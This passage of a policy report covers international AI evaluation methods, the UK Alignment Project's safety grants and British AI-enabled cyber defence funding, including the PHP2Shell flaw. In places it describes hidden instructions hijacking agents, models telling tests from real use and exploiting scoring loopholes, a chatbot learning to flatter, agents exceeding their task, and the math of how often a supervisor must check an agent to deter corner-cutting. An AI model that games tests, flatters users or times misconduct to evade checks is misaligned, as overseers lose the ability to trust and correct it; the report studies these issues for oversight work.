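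Pass rates can also mislead by making an incapable agent look safe. Hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team found that the agents often failed to operate the translated tools, so they could not have carried out the attacker's orders even when they tried. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. France's team concluded that a single pass rate for such a mixture of tasks is extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended separate rates for each kind of task.

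In the second part of the exercise, on hacking, AISI, the European Union's AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 tasks, ten times each, and changed one setting at a time. Most settings had surprisingly little effect compared with the pilot. Two alternative prompts made no clear difference, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt one model but not the other. The report's analysis names Model E as the one affected, but its summary of key findings names Model F.

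The way evaluators combine repeated attempts can change the result more than any of these settings. Each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score on that task is 20%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose of the test.

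One likely reason for the smaller differences is that the teams agreed on a common set-up before they started, whereas in the pilot each team had made its own choices. The network had learned from an earlier hacking test that using AISI's Inspect software throughout saved time and made the records easier to compare, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

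But teams that share software and tasks also share any mistakes in them. The instructions for one hacking task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this directly caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A search of the records found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or time-outs, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Some of these attempts would have failed anyway, but teams that all use the same faulty task can agree closely on a score that is too low.

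### The list of good practices

In February 2026 the network published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* through UK AISI, listing eight points on which its members agree. The members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, check the records for faults, and consider different languages and cultures. Evaluators should also match the settings to the test's purpose, describe each evaluation separately, and write the main findings in terms people without technical training can understand.

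The members left five questions open:

- Should every test start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- How much should they publish, if the details could help someone misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it?

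*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a longer guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July, addresses the problems of the pilot. It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts to find each model's best performance. It also recommends that they record the prompts, settings, model version and hosting company, and investigate any large gap between their own results and published ones. Investigating such gaps might have exposed Singapore's GSM8K error before the teams compared results. When an AI model grades the answers, the guide recommends that people check a representative sample of its decisions.

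The guide also tells evaluators not to tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because that would inflate the result. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test. An evaluator with 200 questions would then have only about 50 left for the final score, which roughly doubles the margin of error compared with using all 200. The guide notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning.

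Most of this advice is sound, but the guide mainly covers tests of what a model can do, which are the easier part of the field. It leaves out the work that bears most directly on safety: attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. The network gives the practical reason that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more work on agents. The members have also started to answer their own open questions. Canada's institute, for example, argues for publishing as much as possible but withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.

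### The International AI Safety Report

To give ministers an overview of the research, the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned a regular scientific report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

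More than 30 people wrote the International AI Safety Report, which summarises existing research and includes no new tests. Specialists reviewed early drafts. A full draft then went to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups, and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. China and India are on the published list of nominating countries, but the United States is not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the companies that reviewed the draft.

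The writers had to consider the comments, but they alone decided what to change. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor or government, so a nominee can give advice without endorsing the result. The advisers, whose opinions differ widely, include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that people should think of AI as a normal technology. The report makes no policy recommendations, which avoids one likely source of disagreement among them.

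The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control than the International AI Safety Report does. Scientists write the IPCC's chapters, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. This makes it awkward for a government to reject the findings later, but it also takes time and lets delegates press for softer wording. A full cycle of IPCC reports takes several years, which would be too slow for AI. Bengio and colleagues can publish every year and no government can block a sentence, but a government that dislikes their report can also ignore it more easily.

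The International AI Safety Report centers on the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may commit to rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. The evidence is uneven even for harms already happening. For example, researchers have documented many cases of fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content but have little systematic data on how common they are. Testing before release has also become less reliable, because more models can tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring.

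The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new United Nations scientific panel on AI will cover broader concerns. Critics of AISI's move towards security complained that it neglected some harms, and the report's narrower scope could leave a similar gap, depending on how well the UN panel does its work.

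### Agreement without power

One objection to both bodies is that their agreements need not change what companies or governments do. The network cannot require a developer to provide a model, delay a release or make its own members follow its guide. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold their new models from AISI, even though both countries were members of the network. The United States is also not listed as a participant in the exercise on agents, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written.

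Supporters can reply that when a rule is based on test results, those results must not depend on who runs the test. If a law had required a score of 80% on SQuAD 2.0, Llama 3.1 would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. A developer could have looked for a laboratory likely to pass its model, or challenged a failing result in court by citing a passing one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for evaluations that others can reproduce.

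This reply justifies the network's work, but not waiting until that work is complete. The evidence dilemma applies to measurement too, and a government can act on a rough result when the possible harm is serious and the result is far from the threshold. Comparable methods matter most when a result is near the threshold. So far, the network's guidance is most detailed for tests of knowledge and skill, but a rule about safety would probably rest on tests of safeguards and agents. In those tests, the network's AI judges and human graders disagreed on up to 41% of tasks. The network could repeat the pilot with those tests, have several institutes assess the same new model without seeing one another's results, and then publish the differences.

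## Grants for safety research: the UK Alignment Project

Better tests can reveal that a model behaves dangerously, but researchers still have to learn how to build models that don't. AISI does some of this research itself and pays outside scientists to do more. In February 2026 it announced grants to 60 teams under its main funding programme, the Alignment Project. Some of the money came from companies whose models AISI tests. By August, AISI no longer expected to run a similar programme that year.

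### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The programme began on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and foundations, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. This was a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at $20 million and calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

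Teams had six weeks to apply. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, which is at most 7.5% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. The winners came from eight countries.

Applicants first sent a short outline. AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria: whether the project is relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce usable results, and whether the team can deliver it. Shortlisted teams spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" from AISI. A separate panel then assessed the final versions.

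The shortlist was due a week after the deadline for outlines, so reviewers may have had little time for each one. Rejected teams received no individual feedback. If each of the 800 teams spent five working days on its outline, the outlines took about 18 working years in total, and more than nine in ten teams received no grant.

AISI received more good proposals than it could afford to fund. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, wrote that about 100 were very promising and that the programme was £13 million to £17 million short. AISI then raised another £12 million from new partners, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government's AI institute. This brought total funding to £27 million.

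The £27 million averages £450,000 for each of the 60 projects, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, £450,000 would pay for three researchers for 18 months. The cash average may be lower, because Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered up to £5 million of its contribution as computing credits. If the £27 million includes all of these credits, the cash average is about £367,000.

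### The research agenda

AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from two questions: how people can stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, and how they can design a system that does not try. The agenda turns these into narrower questions for disciplines including complexity theory, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography. It also covers control protocols.

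The Alignment Project deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. This suits a public funder, since companies already have reason to pay for methods they can use on their next model. But some of these areas may have few researchers because they are unpromising, and it may take years to find out which.

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* deals with how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise a stronger one. Many approaches to safety rely on this supervision, which gets harder as models improve. The supervisor may not be able to do the task itself, so it needs a way to check an answer that is easier than finding one.

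For some mathematical tasks, such a check exists. Multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the usual method. Suppose that a powerful but untrustworthy computer claims the answer is *C*. The supervisor can choose a random column *r* of zeros and ones and test whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of revealing it, so the chance that a wrong answer passes 20 independent tests is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The 20 tests together take about 6% of the work of the full calculation.

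Complexity theorists can look for similar shortcuts for supervising AI, or prove that none exists for a certain type of task. Such a proof would also be useful, because developers would then know not to rely on that kind of supervision. But "this plan will not hurt anyone" is much harder to express mathematically than a multiplication.

The learning theory strand covers why a model that does well in training may act unsafely elsewhere. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot whenever users approve of its answers. The chatbot could learn to be accurate or to tell people what they want to hear. If the users in training can spot every error, both habits get the same reward, and the difference appears only when someone asks about a subject they do not understand. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for research on the factors that decide what a model learns, so that developers can use them as "levers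 of control".

### Three funded projects

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, meaning it should assess claims without pursuing its own goals.

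Scientist AI also tracks where its information came from and how far to trust it. If a web page quotes a minister as saying that a bridge is safe, the system should record this as evidence of what the minister said rather than as evidence about the bridge. One risk is that the written exchange between the components looks sensible but does not reflect how they reached their answer, which would falsely reassure people who read it.

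A second grant supports economists led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They study how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour, and want to apply that work to AI systems. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* describes the aim of this strand as finding incentives that direct "strategic AI agents" towards good outcomes.

A simple example shows the kind of reasoning involved. Suppose that an AI agent gains 2 points if it cuts a corner unnoticed but loses 10 if someone catches it, and that a supervisor checks a share *p* of its work. Cutting corners pays on average only if

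2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* > 0

which is true when *p* is below 1/6. Checking slightly more than 17% of the work would therefore be enough to deter an agent that cared only about its points. A real AI system may not respond to rewards so neatly, and the project includes work on how a system's behaviour adapts to its users over time. The economists will also study what an AI system should remember. Developers can make a system forget, which employers cannot do with their staff. A system with no memory of earlier inspections, for instance, would find it harder to learn when the next one is likely.

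The Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli received a grant to make the results of AI training more predictable. During training, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. Many different sets of numbers can produce equally few errors, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach.

Silverstein and a colleague developed an optimiser that works more like a ball rolling without friction. It keeps moving across the possible solutions, and the time it spends among each kind of solution follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use this to estimate how likely training is to produce one type of model rather than another. The project will test whether the method works on a larger scale and whether it can steer training towards safer solutions.

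The Stanford project has the least direct link with safety. Predicting which solution training will reach helps with safety only if researchers can also tell which solutions are safe. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. AI companies have strong reasons to fund that work themselves. This does not make the project a bad choice, but it shows how hard it is to fund safety research without also funding product improvements.

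### Computing power, advice and conditions

The AWS credits matter because academic teams often lack the computing power to experiment on large models. Teams can also ask for dedicated hardware if their work needs extra security. AISI's own researchers help shape the projects and typically hold monthly calls with the teams, which is useful for an economist or physicist who is new to alignment. Start-ups can receive venture capital instead of a grant, in exchange for a share of the company.

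The payment terms suit established universities better than small organisations. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the programme normally pays monthly in arrears, after teams report on their progress. A university can pay salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit may need savings or a loan to do so. In exceptional cases, AISI may allow one payment in advance.

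The recommended length is four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for those funded by the wider coalition. One likely reason for the shorter length is that the British government's financial year ends in March, only about four months after AISI planned to announce its decisions. Four months is hardly enough to recruit a researcher, let alone test a new theory, but AISI offered to allow for recruitment in the timetable. A grant can pay for part of a doctoral student's work but not for a full four-year doctorate.

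### Company money in a public programme

OpenAI made the largest disclosed contribution, £5.6 million or about 21% of the total. Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic also contribute, alongside British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several foundations and investment funds. AISI has not announced amounts for Microsoft or Anthropic.

AISI has good reasons to take the money. Without the extra £12 million, it could have funded only a little over half as much research. AI companies will benefit from the results, so it is reasonable for them to share the cost as members of what Swann calls a club. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* adds that outside researchers can explore ideas that do not fit a company's plans, and that their work would be especially valuable if today's methods stop working on more advanced models.

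But the arrangement creates two conflicts of interest. AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and may hesitate to criticise companies that support its grant programme. The companies may also prefer some findings to others. For example, OpenAI would not welcome a proof that its main safety technique will fail on stronger models, even though the proof would be valuable to the public.

AISI checks for conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the research sponsors who help a team with its proposal cannot sit on the panel that judges it. OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection and only pays for more of the projects that reviewers have already approved. This is plausible because AISI had drawn up its shortlist before it announced OpenAI's contribution. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer OpenAI's money.

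However, AISI's rules allow each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's assurance covers only its own grant, and Anthropic and Amazon had joined the programme before the first applications arrived. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it did not explain how any funder had used its right to apply its own criteria, or whether a company could decline to pay for a project that the panel had approved.

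The membership of the advisory board raises a similar question. AISI says that the advisers will "guide the direction and research focus" of the programme. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven of them, including Bengio, whose organisation, LawZero, received a grant. The list also includes a research scientist at Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board. Advisers can set a general direction without choosing projects, and there is no evidence that Bengio had a say in LawZero's application. Because leading experts without such ties are hard to find, AISI has a reason to publish who withdrew from which decision, but its announcement does not include this information.

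The rules on publishing and using results matter even more, because safety research is a public good only if others can use it. AISI told applicants it would decide any publication restrictions case by case, depending on who funds the project. Teams own what they invent but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. The licence could help spread a useful technique, but it could also let a company in the coalition use a result that outsiders have not seen. AISI did not rule this out in its answers to applicants.

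City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argues that relying on corporate partners raises questions about independence. In Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, warns against depending too much on foreign technology firms. Civo competes with AWS and would gain if the government bought British services, but computing credits do encourage researchers to build their work around the donor's cloud.

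AISI could address most of these concerns by publishing a table of the 60 projects that shows who paid for each, which funders scored it, and whether the team is free to publish. It could also promise that no company may veto a project or delay its results. AISI might lose a donor by promising this, but it would then learn how much influence that donor had expected.

### No second round in 2026

When it announced the 60 grants, AISI promised to open another round in the summer of 2026. By August, AISI said in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

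Money may be part of the explanation. In February AISI described the £27 million as "available", but according to the August notice it had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If the first round used up the whole fund, a second would have needed new donors or a larger budget. The additional £120 million the Treasury promised AISI in October could pay for another round, but it also has to cover testing and technical standards.

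Staff changes may also have played a part. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving announced that he would leave for family reasons and start a non-profit for alignment research. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team have founded a non-profit called Sequent with researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory start-up. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the programme's funders. There is no evidence that these departures caused AISI to drop the second round, but the alignment team also advises the grant holders.

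The 41 shortlisted teams that did not receive grants had developed full proposals with AISI's help, and AISI had told applicants that they could revise and resubmit in a later round. They now have to look for funding elsewhere. The successful teams face the same problem when their grants end. A mathematician who moves into alignment for a year may be unable to stay in the field, and a university is unlikely to create a permanent post because of a single grant. AI companies can offer steady and much better-paid work, and they may hire the people trained with public money. This would still help safety if those people continued the same research, but they might no longer be free to publish it.

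Private donors are an alternative, but their money is not necessarily steadier. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The grant is about as large as the whole Alignment Project. According to Stan, the next wave of such funding depends on two companies going public. Safety researchers would then depend on the fortunes of the industry they study, even when no AI company pays them directly.

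Unlike these donors, a government can offer funding that does not depend on the price of AI shares. AISI could have split its £27 million into three annual rounds of £9 million, each with about 20 grants. Researchers could then have planned for the next round, and AISI could have learned from the first before it spent the rest. But 40 of the 60 projects would have started one or two years later, which is a long time in AI. Longer grants for a few of the best teams could also keep people in the field.

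### Other ways to fund safety research

AISI's smaller grants spread the risk across cheaper projects. *Strengthening AI resilience* describes AISI's first grant scheme, with 20 awards of up to £200,000 each (at most £4 million in total) for research on protecting systems such as financial markets, health care and transport as they come to rely on AI. A second scheme, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse. In *Grants*, AISI asks applicants to the fund to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's five published criteria don't include this test, though its applicants did have to explain why they needed the money.

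The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funds ambitious and risky research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. The programme concentrates on one approach, so it will produce more knowledge about that approach than the Alignment Project will about any of the many it funds. Researchers aim to build a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and allows only those that meet a stated safety requirement. For an electricity grid, the requirement might be that no line ever carries more than its safe load. If the approach works, it could give much stronger assurance than a set of tests. However, a proof that an action is safe is reliable only if the model is accurate, and a grid is far easier to model than a conversation.

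Canada separates the choice of research from the government more clearly. It launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years. Part of the institute's research follows the government's priorities. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent research organisation, runs the other part, in which scientists propose their own questions. CIFAR and the institute also support the Alignment Project. A five-year budget makes it easier to plan several rounds of grants, and a minister who dislikes a finding has less control over who receives the next grant. The Royal Society's control of the early National Physical Laboratory was a similar arrangement.

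The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds university research in every field of science, using outside experts to review proposals. In 2023 it started a $20 million programme with Open Philanthropy, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, for research on AI systems whose safety can be established with high confidence. NSF grants often run for about three years, which is long enough to hire and train a young researcher. NSF already had reviewers and payment systems, whereas AISI had to build its grant programme from nothing. However, reviewing proposals takes months, and new AI models may make a project out of date before it starts.

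### Do public grants add to private research?

Public money achieves less if it pays for work that companies would have done anyway. Comparing firms that won grants with firms that did not cannot show whether this happened, because the winners were probably stronger to begin with. Two studies of other fields found ways to avoid this problem.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies. Officials ranked the applicants, so she could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, which should have been about equally good. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. The grants seem to have worked by paying for prototypes that let investors judge whether the technology was worth backing. Larger, later grants had little effect on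 investment.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied whole industries in several rich countries. They used changes in defence spending, which often follow political events rather than an industry's prospects. When public funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, the industry's own research spending rose by about 5%. It would have fallen if public money had simply replaced private money.

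Both results are encouraging, but they apply only partly to AI safety. The grants in these studies went largely to companies, which could use the results in their products. Most alignment grants go to universities and non-profits, and a proof about the limits of supervision may never attract an investor. The studies also measured investment and research spending in general. An AI company might respond to the Alignment Project by spending more on research that makes its models more capable while cutting its own safety team.

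If only a few hundred people can do safety research, a grant may just move one of them from a company to a university. The Alignment Project is trying to recruit economists, physicists and mathematicians, which is sensible because it could increase the number of people in the field.

AISI could test this with Howell's method, using the scores of the 101 shortlisted proposals. In two years, it could check how many of the 41 rejected projects went ahead with other money, how many of the 60 teams were still working on alignment, and whether companies had used any of their results. With so few projects, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more in the share of teams still in the field. Counting the rejected projects that went ahead would still help, because if most found other funding, AISI's money probably made less difference than it seemed.

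## Protecting against AI-enabled harm: cyber defence and biosecurity

Research on safer models does little about the models that people have already downloaded. AISI found that open-weight models match the best closed models at hacking within about four to seven months. A government that expects dangerous abilities to spread like this can make likely targets harder to attack. These protections work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI.

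### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury announced four measures of this kind, worth £295 million in total:

| Measure | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Better monitoring, and countermeasures such as vaccines or drugs for priority pathogens |
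| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents that help defend computer systems, including a £25 million fund for British firms |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |

With AISI's additional £120 million, this makes up the £415 million that techUK reports for AI security. The trade association describes the security funding as new money, but the Treasury's wording is less clear. The Treasury calls the biosecurity programme and NERV "new", which may refer to the organisations rather than the money, and it doesn't use the word for the Cyber Shield's £60 million. It also gives no period for any of the four sums, so outsiders can't work out the annual budgets.

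Under the Budget of 28 October, NERV will be part of the NCSC, the cyber defence agency, and the £60 million for the Cyber Shield pays for only its "first phase", according to Professional Security. The Budget also included £154 million to strengthen cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The £154 million may include the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and NERV, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice. The £210 million that DSIT announced in January for the government's own computer systems is separate.

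### How defenders repair a flaw

A software flaw becomes dangerous when somebody writes an exploit, a program or message that uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Defenders have to complete five steps to prevent an attack:

1. Find the flaw. A researcher or an AI model reads the code, or a program called a fuzzer feeds the software millions of strange inputs to see which ones make it crash.
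2. Confirm it. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, so the researcher looks for an input that reliably triggers the fault.
3. Write a repair, or patch. The people who maintain the software change the code and check that other programs still work with it.
4. Release the patch. Everyone who knows about the flaw usually keeps it secret until an agreed date.
5. Install it. Each owner has to discover that the patch exists, test it and update every affected machine.

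AI speeds up the first two steps most, because a computer can generate many suspected flaws and test them automatically. The last two depend more on people. Releasing a patch also puts anyone who is slow to install it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

The British government has made progress on the last step. Narayan, the AI minister, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. To see what this could mean, suppose that these figures are averages and that each exposed system has the same chance of being fixed every day. If the average is *T* days, the share of systems still exposed after *t* days is

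*e*^(−*t*/*T*)

| Time since the patch | Still exposed, 50-day average | Still exposed, eight-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 88% |
| 7 days | 87% | 42% |
| 30 days | 55% | 2% |

The improvement is very large after a month, but it makes little difference on the first day.

### The race to patch PHP

In October 2026, attackers tried to exploit two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when PHP runs out of memory, it abandons its current task and jumps to a clean-up routine. If it was in the middle of building a piece of data, the half-finished piece stays in memory, and the clean-up routine treats it as complete. An attacker can send carefully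 chosen requests to influence what is left in memory and make the server run the attacker's commands.

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but did not consider it urgent, and they disagreed about how to fix it without breaking third-party extensions. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits in early August 2026, using both AI tools and their own expertise. OpenAI funded the work. A researcher at Wiz, a security company that later found the flaws independently, said that no human attacker could have used the bug before.

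The maintainers planned to release a patch on 22 October, about 11 weeks after Calif's discovery. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Amazon's report that one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Nobody knows how that attacker learned of the flaws. The technical details leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers released the patch the next day, a day early.

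Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, recorded thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. It recorded tens of thousands in the following 45 minutes, and few organisations can test and install a patch that quickly. The number reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by that evening.

Two other measures gave defenders more time. Cloudflare began blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. But attackers changed their messages to get past such filters, as IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports. The NCSC told organisations to update at once or disconnect their systems, and the British government took 32 services offline, mostly as a precaution. This was effective, but people could not use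 the services.

The damage is uncertain. Three days after the release, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, said it had seen no successful attack, but Patchstack, a company that sells protection for websites, said it had confirmed several incidents of exploitation. Some intrusions may not be discovered for months.

The patch also left many sites exposed. PHP's maintainers wrote extra patches for some versions they no longer support, but not for version 7.3 or earlier. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reports that about 35% of PHP sites ran versions 5 and 7, while Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of installations used unsupported versions. The two figures may count different things, but either way, many owners had neglected updates for years. Two days after the patch, PHP's maintainers disclosed a related flaw that affected even fully updated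 sites.

In this case, an AI company paid for the first step of the repair, and the delay came later. PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain software that most of the web depends on. Four more engineers at £100,000 each would cost £400,000 a year, which NERV's £70 million would cover for 175 years. More staff might have fixed the problem in 2024, or at least shortened the 11 weeks in which the secret could leak. The Treasury's announcement lists no money for the maintainers of free software, although their work is one of the clearest examples of a public good.

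### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. The competition tested how far AI could take over the first three steps of a repair. Teams built systems that had to find flaws, prove they were real and fix them without human help.

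The organisers hid flaws in copies of widely used open-source programs. Because they knew how many they had planted, they could count the ones that the systems missed, which is impossible when the total is unknown. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a patch that removed it without breaking the program. Wrong answers lowered its score, which discouraged teams from guessing.

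Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. DARPA reported that their systems examined 54 million lines of code. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. A task could involve searching a whole program or checking a recent change to one, so this is not the cost of repairing one flaw.

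The results combine all seven systems, so a user running only one would probably find fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Maintainers might reject a patch that passes their program's tests, for instance because it slows the program down. Even so, these measurements are better than those most programmes of this kind provide.

The $152 covers only running the systems. DARPA and ARPA-H also paid $29.5 million in prizes over the two years, including $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three teams in the final. The prize money alone would have paid for about 194,000 tasks at $152 each, so Swann's argument about high fixed costs applies here. Offering prizes spared the government from having to guess which design would work, but teams that won nothing had to bear their own costs.

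The rules required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million to help add the technology to software that critical infrastructure relies on. Trail of Bits, which came second, adapted its system to run on an ordinary laptop. Attackers can download these tools too, but automatic patching is of little use to them.

The tools did not remove the need for maintainers. Somebody still has to prepare each program for testing, review the patches and keep the tools up to date as AI models change. The competition ended more than a year before the PHP leak, but maintainers still needed weeks to release that patch.

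### The Cyber Shield and NERV

The security minister, Dan Jarvis, first described the British government's planned Cyber Shield in April 2026. *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the NCSC and DSIT will develop it to find weaknesses in old systems and coordinate repairs across the country. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, drew up the blueprint. DARPA's finalists did similar work on individual programs.

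NERV will also look for weaknesses, so the two projects seem to overlap. A sensible division would have NERV find out who is exposed and the Shield act on that information. For example, when the PHP flaws became public, NERV could have listed the hospitals and water companies that used a vulnerable version, and the Shield could have blocked attacks on them until they installed the patch. The government has not said whether it plans to divide the work this way.

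Early trials suggest that AI can find many flaws in government systems, but the published figures are hard to compare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials used frontier AI at internal events to find more than 400 flaws, then had them fixed. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions two pilots that helped find and fix more than a thousand "potential" vulnerabilities. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) cites Narayan's statement that AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector.

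These counts may overlap, and none of them measures how serious the flaws were, how much staff time the repairs took, or how many flaws the tools missed. The government could copy DARPA's method by planting harmless flaws in test copies of its systems and publishing how many the tools find, how many they repair correctly, and at what cost.

Stan also points out that the Treasury did not say when the tools will be in use or how far they will act without human oversight. The attacks on PHP increased so quickly that a defence that waited for a committee's approval would have been useless. But an agent that makes a bad repair on its own could stop a hospital's systems from working. The harm could be similar to that caused in 2024, when criminals attacked Synnovis, which provides blood tests and other laboratory services to the National Health Service. That attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments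 and procedures and contributed to a patient's death, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament.

One compromise would let agents take steps that are easy to reverse, such as blocking suspicious traffic, but require a person to approve changes to software. The agents would also need strict limits on what they can access, since AISI's incident in July showed that agents can go beyond their task. The government is considering a regulatory sandbox in which companies could test defensive agents under supervision. This could provide evidence about the right limits before the agents run on critical systems.

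### Neglected basics

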